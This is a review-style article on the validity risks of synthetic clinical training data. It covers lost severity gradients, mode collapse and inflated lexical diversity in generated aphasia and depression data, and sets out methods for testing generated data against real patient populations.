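# Validity Risks of Synthetic Training Data for Clinical AI: Lost Severity Gradients, Mode Collapse and Inflated Lexical Diversity

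## What synthetic clinical data is and what it must preserve

Synthetic clinical data is patient text or records generated by a program and used in place of material from real patients. It can be a transcript of a stroke survivor describing a picture, a completed depression questionnaire, or a message to a clinic. Most of it is used to train software, and some gives student clinicians simulated patients to practise on. The field is young. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, counted 59 peer-reviewed biomedical studies from 2020 to April 2025 that used language models to generate data, all but six of them from 2023 or later.

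A synthetic transcript can misrepresent an illness in ways that close reading may not reveal. To detect this, a reader has to know whether severe cases in the dataset sound worse than mild ones, how many of each there are, and how much patients with the same diagnosis differ from one another.

### Why real patient data is scarce

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain injury, usually a stroke. People with aphasia may struggle to find words, say "foot" for "shoe" or "duther" for "mother", leave out small grammatical words, or interrupt their speech with "um" and false starts. The main collection of their speech is AphasiaBank, a shared database of recordings and transcripts that began in 2007. Fromm and MacWhinney (2026), in *AphasiaBank*, call it the only openly available source of spoken language in aphasia.

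AphasiaBank is small. *Towards a Method for Synthetic Generation of Persons with Aphasia Transcripts* (Pittman, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 600 people with aphasia, against the billions of word fragments used to train language models. AphasiaBank's *English PWA Protocol Data* page (PWA means persons with aphasia) gives a headline count of 476, but the collections it lists add up to 564, with one more in progress. Fromm and MacWhinney's "thousands" refers to files, and each speaker contributes several. Fewer speakers are available for any one task. *The curious case of the Cat Rescue* began with 641 English transcripts and ended with 384 speakers who had described the picture under study. Most of the drop came from repeat recordings of the same people.

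Privacy explains part of the shortage. A video of someone struggling to speak identifies that person, and AphasiaBank password-protects its recordings, giving access to researchers, educators and licensed clinicians who accept its rules. Hospital text is harder to get. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reports that removing identifying details is imperfect and costly, and that hospitals' own data rules limit reuse.

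Expert labeling also takes a lot of time. To score how much a person with aphasia manages to convey, a trained rater goes through the transcript word by word and marks each correct information unit (CIU), a word that is intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative about the topic. Fillers and repetitions do not count. Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* that two trained raters took roughly five months to do this for 47 people, each of whom gave about six speech samples at each of two sessions.

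Severe cases are the scarcest. AphasiaBank's standard speaking tasks proved too hard for the most impaired participants, so researchers designed a separate one around pictures of famous people. The newest collection, which Stark, Meinert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing the NEURAL Research Lab Data Set*, has 89 people with aphasia, most mildly affected. *The Influence of Aphasia Type and Severity on Sentence Comprehension* covers 64 stroke patients, of whom five had severe aphasia and three very severe, so few that the researchers merged the two groups. Even after combining 25 speech datasets across several disorders, *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) has only 78 severe speakers, against 371 mild ones. Severely impaired people also say less, so each adds little text. In the 16 transcripts that Pittman and Medina-Santos's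 team picked to span the range of severity, severe aphasia contributed 11 of the 1,893 words.

Developers most need synthetic severe cases where they have the least real speech to imitate or to check the results against.

### Generators and their uses

A rule-based generator builds records from templates and fixed probabilities that people write. Pittman and Phillips's team made one for the Cat Rescue task, in which a speaker describes a drawing of a cat stuck in a tree, a man climbing after it, a dog barking below and a fire truck arriving. Their program starts from five sentences taken from real transcripts. At each word it may drop the word, insert a filler, or substitute a speech error, with a separate probability for each operation at each severity level. It never changes a short list of protected words, including "tree." One transcript begins "The um cat is stuck yup up tree." The full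 design yields 2,500 transcripts at each of four levels, 10,000 in all, built from the same five sentences. Because the builder sets the probabilities, the builder knows exactly what "severe" means in the data, but the output contains only the kinds of variation the builder thought to include.

A language-model generator is a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt or fine-tune to write patient text or to answer as a patient. Prompting is more common. Rao and colleagues found it in about three quarters of their 59 studies, and fine-tuning in a fifth. For comparison with their rule-based program, Pittman and Phillips's team prompted two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with written instructions for each severity level. The prompt for severe aphasia called for a telegraphic style with short phrases and missing function words. With this method, the developer chooses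 the severity label before the model writes the text, and whatever the model returns gets that label. Apartsin and Aperstein consider this a large saving because nobody has to annotate the text, but they caution that someone still needs to check that it matches the intended label. The text can also stray far from the drawing it is supposed to describe. In one Llama transcript, bystanders use a pulley to lower the cat onto a blanket, but the drawing shows neither a pulley nor a blanket.

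People use the output of both kinds of generator to train models and to teach clinicians. The models might score CIUs or sort patients' messages by urgency. Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, reviewed 94 studies and concluded that synthetic text could replace real documents in some cases, and that adding it to real documents helped in almost all. In teaching, speech-language pathologists can practise scoring on generated transcripts, and trainee counsellors can interview simulated clients. *AphaVoice* (2026) presents a text-to-speech model that gives a simulated aphasia patient a voice.

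How much a fault matters depends on the use. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues noticed that somewhat incoherent text did little harm when it was used only to train a model, but text for students would need to be more coherent. Incorrect severity is harmful in both uses, because models learn a false boundary between mild and severe cases and students form wrong expectations of how patients present.

### Severity levels on two scales

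A severity level is one of an ordered set of clinical categories, such as mild, moderate and severe. Most of the examples below come from two scales.

The Aphasia Quotient comes from the Western Aphasia Battery, a test of speaking, understanding speech, naming and repetition. It runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means worse aphasia. The AphasiaBank speakers in *SpeechDx* (2026), a set of tests for clinical speech software, score 67.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1.

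The PHQ-8 is a depression questionnaire with eight items: low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite, low self-worth or guilt, concentration, and slowed or restless movement. The respondent rates how often each problem has come up in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals meaning worse depression. The aphasia bands below follow *A feasibility randomised waitlist-controlled trial of a personalised multi-level language treatment*, and the depression bands follow *PHQ-8 Days*.

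| Level | Aphasia Quotient | PHQ-8 total |
|---|---|---|
| None or not significant | 93.8 and above | 0–4 |
| Mild | 76 up to 93.8 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 51–75 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | no such band | 15–19 |
| Severe | 26–50 | 20–24 |
| Very severe | 0–25 | no such band |

The most important PHQ-8 cut-off in practice is 10. According to *PHQ-8 Days*, it has 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity for major depression, meaning that 88 of every 100 people with the disorder score 10 or more and 88 of every 100 without it score below 10. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a later meta-analysis that put both figures at 86% and confirmed 10 as the best cut-off. A generator that adds two points to everyone's score therefore not only raises the average but also moves people who scored 8 or 9 across the threshold at which a clinician would look further.

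Severity labels are harder to compare across studies than scores. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* puts every Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 50 into one "severe" class, which includes what others call very severe. Synthetic transcripts have no score to compare because nobody took the test, and their labels record the severity the developer asked for.

The severity gradient is the graded change in language or symptoms that real patients show from one severity level to the next. For example, a man in Stark's collection with an Aphasia Quotient of 21.8 retold Cinderella in 17 words, and in five words about a week later. A man with a quotient of 78.6 used 52 words and then 64. These are only two people, and Stark's team had excluded both because their stories were too short for its analysis. For the same reason, it excluded a healthy participant who used 59 words, so length alone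 will not separate mild aphasia from none.

### Validity

Synthetic training data for clinical AI is valid when it preserves the differences between clinical categories that real patients show, in realistic proportions. Judging this requires comparing it with a reference corpus of real patient data or text by trained human actors.

Here *s* is the severity level and *x* is a transcript or a set of answers. Among real patients, *p*(*s*) is the share of people at each level, and *p*(*x* | *s*) is the distribution of what people at that level say. The generator has its own versions, *q*(*s*) and *q*(*x* | *s*). Validity requires that *q*(*x* | *s*) be close to *p*(*x* | *s*) at every level, in spread as well as average, and that *q*(*s*) either match *p*(*s*) or differ from it by an amount the builder has documented.

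If 5% of real patients are severe, a dataset builder can legitimately make 25% of the records severe to give a classifier enough examples. Anyone who needs the true proportions can recover them by counting each severe record as a fifth of a record and scaling up the rest. Reweighting cannot help if the records marked "severe" contain mild speech, or if the set has no severe records.

Synthetic data must also preserve how severe each level is, not just the order of the levels. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests 17 language models as simulated patients on the PHQ-9, which adds a ninth item on thoughts of death or self-harm and has the same bands up to 19. Models instructed to simulate mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression gave median totals of 12, 17, 21 and 25, respectively. These are in the right order, but the median for each of the lower three levels was one band too high.

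Validity is easy to confuse with fluency and plausibility, which are simpler to check. Fluent text is grammatical and coherent, which for aphasia may even be a bad sign. Plausible text describes a patient who could exist. Apartsin and Aperstein separate the checks, in order, into text quality, the correctness of clinical facts, the quality of the whole dataset, and the performance of models trained on it. A dataset can pass the early checks and fail the later ones. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four language models fill in questionnaires as adults from 120 demographic groups. Of the simulated people with raised depression scores, 97.3% met a basic diagnostic rule that low mood or loss of interest must be among the symptoms, so they looked sound individually. But none of the 14,400 draws produced a severe case, and a real population has severe cases.

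Privacy is separate from clinical fidelity, since a close copy of real transcripts may be clinically faithful and still expose the people in it, while a file of random words exposes nobody but has no clinical value. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues warn that the two aims can conflict, because making synthetic text more like the originals raises the risk of reproducing an identifiable patient's details.

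### Three ways to fail

A synthetic dataset has lost its severity gradient when its severity labels vary but the impairment in its simulated patients does not. For example, a generator might write "The cat is, um, up in the tree and a man is climbing to get it" for mild aphasia and "The cat is, uh, stuck in the tree and, um, a man climbs up to get it" for severe aphasia. The second speaker hesitates one more time but still tells the whole story, whereas a real person with severe aphasia might manage only "cat... tree... man, no, man."

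Mode collapse occurs when a generator's outputs cluster around a few typical forms and miss much of the real range. It differs from model collapse, in which models get worse as developers train them repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A generator with mode collapse might produce three depressed patients who say "I can't sleep and nothing is fun any more," "My sleep is bad and I don't enjoy things," and "I lie awake and I've dropped my hobbies." Each is believable, but all three describe the same two symptoms, insomnia and loss of interest. The generator would miss the man who sleeps twelve hours a day and the student who complains only of poor concentration and feeling worthless. In *The Average Patient*, two real people with the same total score differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients with that total.

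Inflated lexical diversity means that synthetic speech uses a wider vocabulary than real patients with equally severe impairment do. A synthetic transcript of very severe aphasia might run "feline... perched... bough... rescuer... ascending". The pauses look right, but a person who has lost most of their words is more likely to say "cat" three times than to say "bough".

A single dataset can have lost severity gradients, mode collapse and inflated lexical diversity, and these faults can easily have a common cause. If a developer asks a language model for a thousand descriptions of the cat picture, most will tell the whole story in the model's typical way. Asking for "severe" cases adds pauses but leaves the story intact. Random sampling varies the wording, so the cat becomes a kitten, a feline or a furry friend, and the dataset's vocabulary grows larger than any patient's. A reviewer who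 measures only vocabulary will conclude that the dataset is varied.

Pittman and Phillips's data come close to this, though the evidence is spread across two generators. Their reference corpus had twelve real transcripts, eight of them from people with aphasia. In a standard stretch of 50 words, or the whole transcript if it was shorter, the healthy speakers used about 38 different words and the speakers with aphasia about 29. In the Llama transcripts, that count rose from about 39 at the mild level to 48 at the very severe level, where transcripts still averaged 99 words in length. Vocabulary was inflated, and its severity gradient was reversed. Mistral did better, because its transcripts shrank from about 110 words at the mild level to 35 at the very severe level, and their vocabulary shrank too. Eight transcripts per level from each model are too few to tell whether either had collapsed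 into a few forms. The rule-based set is large enough to judge, and the researchers acknowledge that its transcripts show little diversity, particularly within a single severity level.

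## Putting severity into generated text and testing that it is there

A developer who wants a transcript of severe aphasia can use rules to degrade a healthy speaker's transcript, or describe the impairments to a language model and have it write one. Pittman and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on the Cat Rescue drawing, with the same four severity levels. The study's one clinical measure, the percentage of words that are correct information units (CIUs), moved in opposite directions under the two methods.

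### The aphasia study, step by step

The rule-based generator starts with five error-free sentences that tell the cat's story in order. It then alters them word by word by dropping a word, inserting a filler or substituting an error, with a separate probability for each operation at each severity level. All the impairment in a transcript therefore comes from these three operations.

One line of its output, "The fire department uh-huh to rescue the dog," shows all three operations. The program dropped "came", inserted "uh-huh" and replaced "cat" with "dog".

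For the language-model generator, Pittman's team prompted Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts per severity level. The sample prompt for mild aphasia specifies natural speech with an occasional hesitation. The moderate prompt specifies talking around missing words, making a few errors and leaving out a couple of key details. The severe prompt specifies telegraphic speech with invented words and a self-correction, and the very severe prompt specifies bursts of one or two words with long pauses and failed starts. Each model generated eight transcripts per level. The sampling settings allowed varied wording and did not penalize repeated words.

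A program then counted the words and CIUs in every transcript.

| Generator | Measure | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Words | 34.6 | 35.4 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Rules | CIU % | 91.3 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Words | 94.3 | 98.5 | 71.8 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | CIU % | 87.5 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Words | 136.6 | 131.1 | 106.3 | 95.9 |
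| Llama 3.1 8B | CIU % | 88.7 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 94.3 |

The rules lowered the CIU percentage by six or seven points at each step in severity. The transcripts stay at about 35 words throughout, while the words that are not CIUs rise from 3 per transcript at the mild level to 10 at the very severe level. This happens because the rules add more fillers as severity rises, and the counter leaves fillers out of the CIUs. The fall in the percentage therefore mostly confirms that the program ran as written. The rules also fail to reproduce the shorter speech of real people with severe aphasia, because the generator makes all of its speakers get through the same five sentences.

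The percentage rose with severity for both language models. Llama's rose at every level, while Mistral's dipped slightly at the moderate level and then rose by eight percentage points. By this measure, the most impaired speakers in the dataset are the most informative.

The evidence is thin, and Pittman's team acknowledges most of the reasons. The samples are small, and the CIU counter ignores context, so the team states that its output is not clinically reliable. Word counts are more reliable, but the study has two sets that differ. In the vocabulary analysis, the rule-based transcripts shrink from 36.5 words to 30.0 as severity rises, but in the CIU analysis they do not shrink at all. Mistral's mild transcripts average 110 words in one analysis and 94 in the other.

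The human comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the eight transcripts from people with aphasia are not split by severity. The team compared their average with an average over all four synthetic levels, which a generator could match perfectly even if its severity gradient were flat or reversed. The team's conclusion that Mistral captures the decline best is based on the direction in which clinicians expect language to change. Nobody had measured how much real speakers change from one level to the next when describing this picture.

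### Why a model told to sound impaired stays informative

Part of the rise in CIU percentage comes from the style that the prompts ask for. The percentage falls when a speaker adds fillers or other words that convey nothing. Telegraphic speech raises it by dropping small connecting words, including conjunctions, which Pittman's counter does not count as CIUs. Mild Mistral transcripts average about 12 non-CIU words, while very severe ones average 1.4, even though the very severe prompt calls for pauses and failed starts.

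The counter also ignores context, which adds to this. One printed Mistral transcript, in the style requested for the most impaired speakers, opens "Uh... found... cat, umm, in tree" and goes on to mention food, water, a vet checkup, an animal shelter and a good home, none of which is in the drawing. It has 25 words. A program that only removes the three fillers and one "and" would credit 21 of them, or 84%, a nearly healthy score. A human scorer looking at the drawing might credit "cat", "in", "tree" and, generously, the four words saying that the cat is very scared and needs help. That makes 7 of 25, or 28%, which would suggest severe impairment.

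Better scoring would lower the percentages, but it would not give the model a language impairment. A woman with aphasia can see what is happening in the drawing but cannot find the words for it, whereas a language model has the words and the prompt only specifies how to deliver them. The severe and very severe sample prompts describe the form of the speech in detail but include almost nothing about what the speaker fails to convey. Only the moderate prompt includes an instruction to leave out details.

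Researchers who simulate schoolchildren have run into the same difficulty. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term competence leakage for cases where a model trained to give helpful and accurate answers shows knowledge or reasoning that the person it is playing should not have. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took a standardized reading test in the role of a primary school pupil and correctly answered inference and vocabulary questions that real pupils find hard. On a reading test the leak produces a score that is too high, and in a picture description it produces a complete story with pauses in it.

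Safety training is an extra obstacle to simulating depression. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) point out in *PSI-Bench*, a test of simulated depressed patients, that it limits how far a model can imitate depressive speech. A prompt for severe depression therefore has to work against tendencies that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

Rules avoid these problems because they remove words directly, but their results vary too little. If every word in a 35-word transcript has the same fixed chance of being informative, the standard deviation of CIU percentages within a severity level will be only about 5 points at the mild level and 8 at the very severe level. Real patients also vary for other reasons, such as their type of aphasia, their education and whether they are having a bad day.

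### A test of the gradient

A proper test measures the direction of change with severity instead of relying on the expected one. The reviewer should first choose what to measure, before seeing any synthetic text.

The measures must be ones that change with severity in real patients, and some plausible measures do not. In *Expanding the scope*, people with aphasia told a story from pictures, and raters scored it in several ways. The number of main concepts (the key statements a listener needs to follow the story) rose with the Aphasia Quotient, with a correlation of 0.62, and so did the organisation of the story (0.61). Scores for language use showed no significant relation to severity, so they would be a poor choice for checking whether generated text has a severity gradient.

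Total word count is also a useful measure of severity. *Normative Clinical Language Data and Task Specific Effects*, by Stark and Themistocleous, cites earlier work in which the total word count of people with aphasia mostly reflected their overall severity. In the paper's own analysis of 9,955 speech samples from 1,394 people with and without neurological conditions, the speaking task affected nearly every kind of language measure. Retelling a story brings out more complex sentences than describing a picture does. Synthetic Cat Rescue descriptions therefore need to be compared with real Cat Rescue descriptions, because a comparison with Cinderella retellings would introduce differences unrelated to the generator.

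*The curious case of the Cat Rescue* provides such a reference because it reports the severity of its 384 speakers' aphasia. A reviewer could use their transcripts to measure the real severity gradient on the same task that Pittman's team simulated.

The same people should then score real and synthetic transcripts in one mixed pile, with the severity labels hidden. This is slow, but *Development and Real‐Time Clinical Application of New Transcription‐Less Discourse Assessment Approaches* (Alyahya, 2025) describes a faster method for Arabic speakers. The examiner uses a checklist of content words that healthy speakers use for each task, and ticks them off while the patient is talking. The live scores agreed closely with scores from full transcripts (intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). A similar checklist would suit synthetic text well, because scorers could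 immediately spot a "very severe" speaker who names everything in the picture.

The reviewer then compares the two gradients in three respects.

The weakest requirement is that the averages at each severity level fall in the same order as in real patients. In Pittman's data, Llama's word count falls at every level, while Mistral's rises from mild to moderate before it falls, so Llama does better on order. But Llama's texts for very severe aphasia still contain 96 to 99 words, compared with 27 to 35 for Mistral's. Real speakers with aphasia averaged 76 words across all severities.

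The step size is *m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₊₁, where *m*ₖ is the average at level *k*. Each synthetic step should be about as large as the corresponding real one.

Some people with moderate aphasia tell the story better than some with mild aphasia. This overlap between neighbouring severity levels can be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen speaker from the milder level scores higher than a randomly chosen speaker from the more severe one. A value of 0.5 means the levels are indistinguishable, and 1 means they never overlap.

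The correlations of about 0.6 in *Expanding the scope* indicate roughly how much overlap to expect. At that size, severity accounts for a little under 40% of the variation in the score, and the rest comes from other differences between people.

The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose raters have scored CIU percentages for real speakers and two generators, and the scores at each severity level follow a bell curve.

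| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Very severe | Standard deviation | Chance that the milder speaker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 78 | 64 | 48 | 30 | 16 | 0.73, 0.76, 0.79 |
| Generator A | 84 | 81 | 78 | 75 | 6 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Generator B | 78 | 64 | 48 | 30 | 4 | above 0.99 at every step |

Both generators put the severity levels in the right order. Generator A compresses a 48-point range into 9 points, and its very severe speakers are about as informative as real mild ones. A classifier trained on A would wrongly learn that someone who conveys 75% of the story has very severe aphasia. Generator B gets every average exactly right and would pass any test that looks only at averages, but its levels barely overlap. A classifier trained on B would learn that severity can easily be read from a single score, and it would be confidently wrong about many real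 patients who fall between two levels.

### How often chance produces a gradient

Finding the levels in the expected order is also weak evidence because it can happen by chance. Four levels can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and only one is the expected order. A measure unrelated to severity will therefore produce that order about 4% of the time (1 in 24).

Few studies use only one measure. Pittman et al. calculated five measures of length and vocabulary for each level before turning to CIUs. If five measures were unrelated to severity and independent of one another, the chance that none of them put the levels in the right order would be (23/24)⁵ ≈ 0.81. At least one would therefore do so about 19% of the time, and the developer could report it as a gradient.

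Two common practices make it more likely that a measure will pass by chance. Deciding after seeing the results whether a measure should rise or fall doubles its chance of passing to 1 in 12, and the chance that at least one of five measures passes becomes 35%. Merging levels raises the chance further. Many reviewers will have to merge the two most severe levels of their reference, as *The Influence of Aphasia Type and Severity on Sentence Comprehension* did. The remaining three levels have only six possible orders, so an unrelated measure puts them in the right order 1 time in 6, and at least one of five does so about 60% of the time.

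Measures of the same transcripts are related, since longer transcripts contain more CIUs and more different words. The true figure for five measures therefore usually lies between the 4% for one measure and the 19% for five independent ones. For the same reason, agreement among five measures is much weaker evidence than five separate confirmations.

The remedy is to choose one or two measures in advance and analyze the individual transcripts instead of the four averages. A permutation test shuffles the severity labels among the transcripts several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a trend at least as strong as the real one. If that happens in 1 shuffle in 1,000, chance is a poor explanation for the trend.

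Sample size determines how small a difference such a test can detect. With a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the invented data for real speakers above, the average of eight transcripts has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 8. The test could not reliably detect a real step of 7 points between severity levels. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 points takes 128 transcripts at each level. A generator can produce these in minutes, but 128 people with very severe aphasia are much harder to recruit. The number of real transcripts will therefore usually limit the test's precision, and the reviewer should report the real gradient with its uncertainty.

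### Turning severity up inside the model

Some researchers alter the model's internal workings instead of prompting it to produce impaired language. This lets them adjust severity by degrees, as they can with rules, while the model still writes the text.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, simulate patients with cognitive impairment in conversation with a therapist. They first have a language model write pairs of examples, one impaired and one healthy, for a given problem such as poor memory. From the difference between the model's internal states on the two sides of each pair, they calculate a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards that problem. While the model is writing, they add this vector to its internal state at some tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) and not at others:

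h′ₜ = hₜ + zₜ · v, where zₜ is 1 with probability *s* and otherwise 0.

Here hₜ is the state at token *t*, v is the steering vector, and *s* is the severity. About one token in five gets the push at *s* = 0.2 and four in five at *s* = 0.8, while the strength of each push stays the same. When the team pushed at every token instead, the impairment was just as visible, but judges found it harder to rank the dialogues by severity (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.77 for the full method).

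Zhang's team asked judges to rank three dialogues, one mild, one moderate and one severe, by severity. When the team set severity with the dial, the rankings matched the intended order with a score of 0.92 for human judges and 0.94 for a language model. When the team instead described the severity in a prompt, scores for simulated reasoning problems were about 0.5. This is the best direct evidence that a dial puts severity into text more reliably than a prompt description does.

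The result concerns only the order of the severity levels. The team left gaps between its three settings to make the levels easy to tell apart, which also removes the overlap seen in real patients. Zhang and colleagues state that *s* does not translate into scores on a clinical test such as the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point screening test on which lower scores mean worse impairment. The steering vector also comes from examples that a language model invented, so it pushes text towards the model's portrayal of memory loss.

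Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced a severity gradient on a clinical scale in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They fine-tuned a model on AphasiaBank speech to find which of its components responded most to Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical, and which responded most to Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They then disabled more and more of those components, from 0.5% to 2% of the model's total, and tested the damaged model on the Western Aphasia Battery items that work in text.

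The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 on the Aphasia Quotient, a scale clinicians use for patients, just above the 93.8 cut-off for aphasia. The score fell steadily as the dose of damage increased, so the severity gradient was preserved. Damaging randomly chosen components also lowered the score, but by less.

The falling score does not establish that the damaged model talks like a patient with the same quotient. When asked how it was, one model with "Wernicke" damage replied, "You are not an AI model." *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) applied similar damage and did compare the output with real speech samples, aiming to reproduce the profiles of the two aphasia types. This harder comparison is the one that matters, and the evidence from it is less favorable.

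Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, switched off between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of a model at a time and collected 112,426 outputs from five small models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model that an earlier study had validated against human experts, to check each output and 6,000 samples of real speech from AphasiaBank for the same list of aphasia symptoms.

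| Symptom | Real speech samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding failure (anomia) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The damaged models almost never had trouble finding words, the most familiar complaint in aphasia. Instead, they got stuck in loops, which is how language models tend to fail. Some of the looping arose because Roll's team generated text by always taking the most probable next word, but the difference in word-finding is too large to attribute to that setting. A model can therefore get steadily worse, and even lose points on an aphasia test at a steady rate, while showing a pattern of errors that no patient has.

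The gradient test needs a way to avoid mistaking machine failures for impairment. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) has a method that others could copy. It trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts with an extra category, "model scrambles", for machine failures such as loops and stray brackets. It then searched for ways to damage a model so that the classifier would label its output as aphasia and not as scrambling. This search reached the target in 38 of 42 attempts, compared with at most 10 for searches that relied on statistical resemblance to patients' speech. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers from damaged models.

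The same team calculated a steering vector from real transcripts by subtracting the model's average internal state on healthy speech from its average on the speech of people with one type of aphasia. Real transcripts are a better starting point than invented examples. The work covers types of aphasia, not severity, and for each model the team looked for the weakest steering that would produce the target type. Someone could do the same subtraction between moderate and severe speakers, but would still need to check the steering strength against real patients.

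### Depression, dementia and suicide risk

Outside aphasia, most checks on severity have tested only whether the generated texts fall in the right order. *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents twelve simulated patients with depression, three at each of four severity levels. Each has a life story, up to four main symptoms and a score on the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 63. One model wrote sample dialogues for each patient, and a second model estimated the depression score from them. If the estimate was off by five or more points, the first model rewrote the dialogues.

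To test whether the text conveyed severity, the team had four language models pick the patient more at risk in each of the 66 possible pairs. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, was right on 57 pairs (86%), and the weakest was right on 76%. Guessing would give 50%.

Of the 66 pairs, 12 match patients at the same severity level and 54 at different levels. DeepSeek got 4 of the 12 same-level pairs wrong (33%) and 5 of the 54 different-level pairs wrong (9%), which is roughly how a graded set should behave. However, some errors were large. Judges sometimes placed Marco, a severe patient with a score of 38, below moderate patients with scores of 28 and 23.

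Two clinical psychologists who had not worked on the design then interviewed all twelve patients. They rated the severe patients as no less fluent than the minimal ones, and the average rating for humanness, naturalness and fluency rose with severity, from 3.83 to 4.28 out of 5. Ratings of how well the depression itself came across fell from 3.96 to 3.71, partly because the severe patients engaged less. Wang and colleagues considered this realistic, since severely depressed people tend to withdraw. But they used no real patient data, so this interpretation can't be checked against a measured gradient. Language models also wrote the dialogues, screened them and judged the pairs, and the models may represent severe depression in a similar way that doesn't match real patients.

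Simulated patients may also stop matching their severity label as the conversation goes on. Hoang and colleagues followed simulated depressed patients over 16 turns and sorted each message by whether the speaker was still stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or changing. In reference conversations by volunteers and actors, more than 40% of messages were still stuck at every point in the 16 turns. The simulated patients began to move on at about the third turn, and their messages turned positive soon afterwards. A patient labelled severe might therefore sound severe for a few exchanges and then recover unrealistically fast. Tests of a severity gradient in dialogue should score the opening and closing turns separately.

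Synthetic records can lose severity through the design of the patient stories, before a model generates any text. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) generated mental health records from 12,960 patient stories, which combined every diagnosis, including moderate depression and severe depression with psychotic symptoms, with every value of the other details. As a result, exactly half the patients at each diagnosis have been detained in hospital under the Mental Health Act, and one in five has suicidal thoughts, whether the depression is moderate or severe and psychotic. This flaw is visible only across the whole set of stories. A professor of mental health nursing found the patients mostly realistic, while noting errors in medication and diagnostic procedure, but the review covered 24 texts for each type of document and model, and the reviewer would have seen them one at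 a time. The design suits the study's purpose, which was to look for bias. However, a model trained on these records to recognise severity would learn that detention and suicidal thoughts carry no information about how ill someone is.

Dementia research often has no severity gradient to preserve because the labels have only two values. *LLMCARE* (2025) generated synthetic picture descriptions as either impaired or healthy to help a classifier detect cognitive impairment. The real impaired speakers in its data had MMSE scores from 3 up into the twenties. Someone with a score of 3 can barely take part in a conversation, while someone in the twenties may describe a picture with only a few lapses. The label "impaired" covers both and gives the generator no basis for writing them differently, so the resulting data cannot be used to train a model that tracks decline.

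In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) released 516 real posts from an online suicide forum. A psychiatrist rated each post on a four-step scale: general signs of risk, suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and attempt. A developer of synthetic crisis messages could use these posts as a reference for all three parts of the gradient test.

Krishnan and colleagues used them to test automated scorers, and their results are a reason for caution about checking synthetic severity by machine. Commercial moderation tools separated high-risk posts from low-risk ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms). Their average F1 across the four individual levels was 0.395, because they put too many posts in the most severe category. Language models applying a clinical scale make smaller errors. Patil and Tao (2025), in *Evaluating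 LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, tested six of them on a seven-point scale and found that most errors fell between neighbouring levels. Such a scorer could confirm the order of severity levels in a synthetic dataset, but its errors would make it hard to measure the size of the steps between levels and how much they overlap. A moderation tool would be worse, since it could report many severe cases in a dataset that has hardly any.

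## Comparing simulated patients with a real population

A program that simulates 1,000 adults could give every one of them a score of 8 on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. A clinician reading any one record would see a plausible case of mild depression. The error is visible only when the whole set is compared with a real population, in which about three quarters of adults score 4 or less and a few score 20 or more.

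Reading generated records one at a time is still a common way to check them. The systematic review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* found that 56% of studies now include structured checks of clinical realism, often by having experts judge patients' timelines. In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*, three physicians each rated the realism of 100 participants in a blood pressure trial from 0 to 10, without knowing which half were real and which half were generated. The real participants averaged 5.26 and the generated ones 5.18. The ratings could have come out the same if the program had produced too many participants of one believable kind, though it may well not have.

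### The audit and its yardstick

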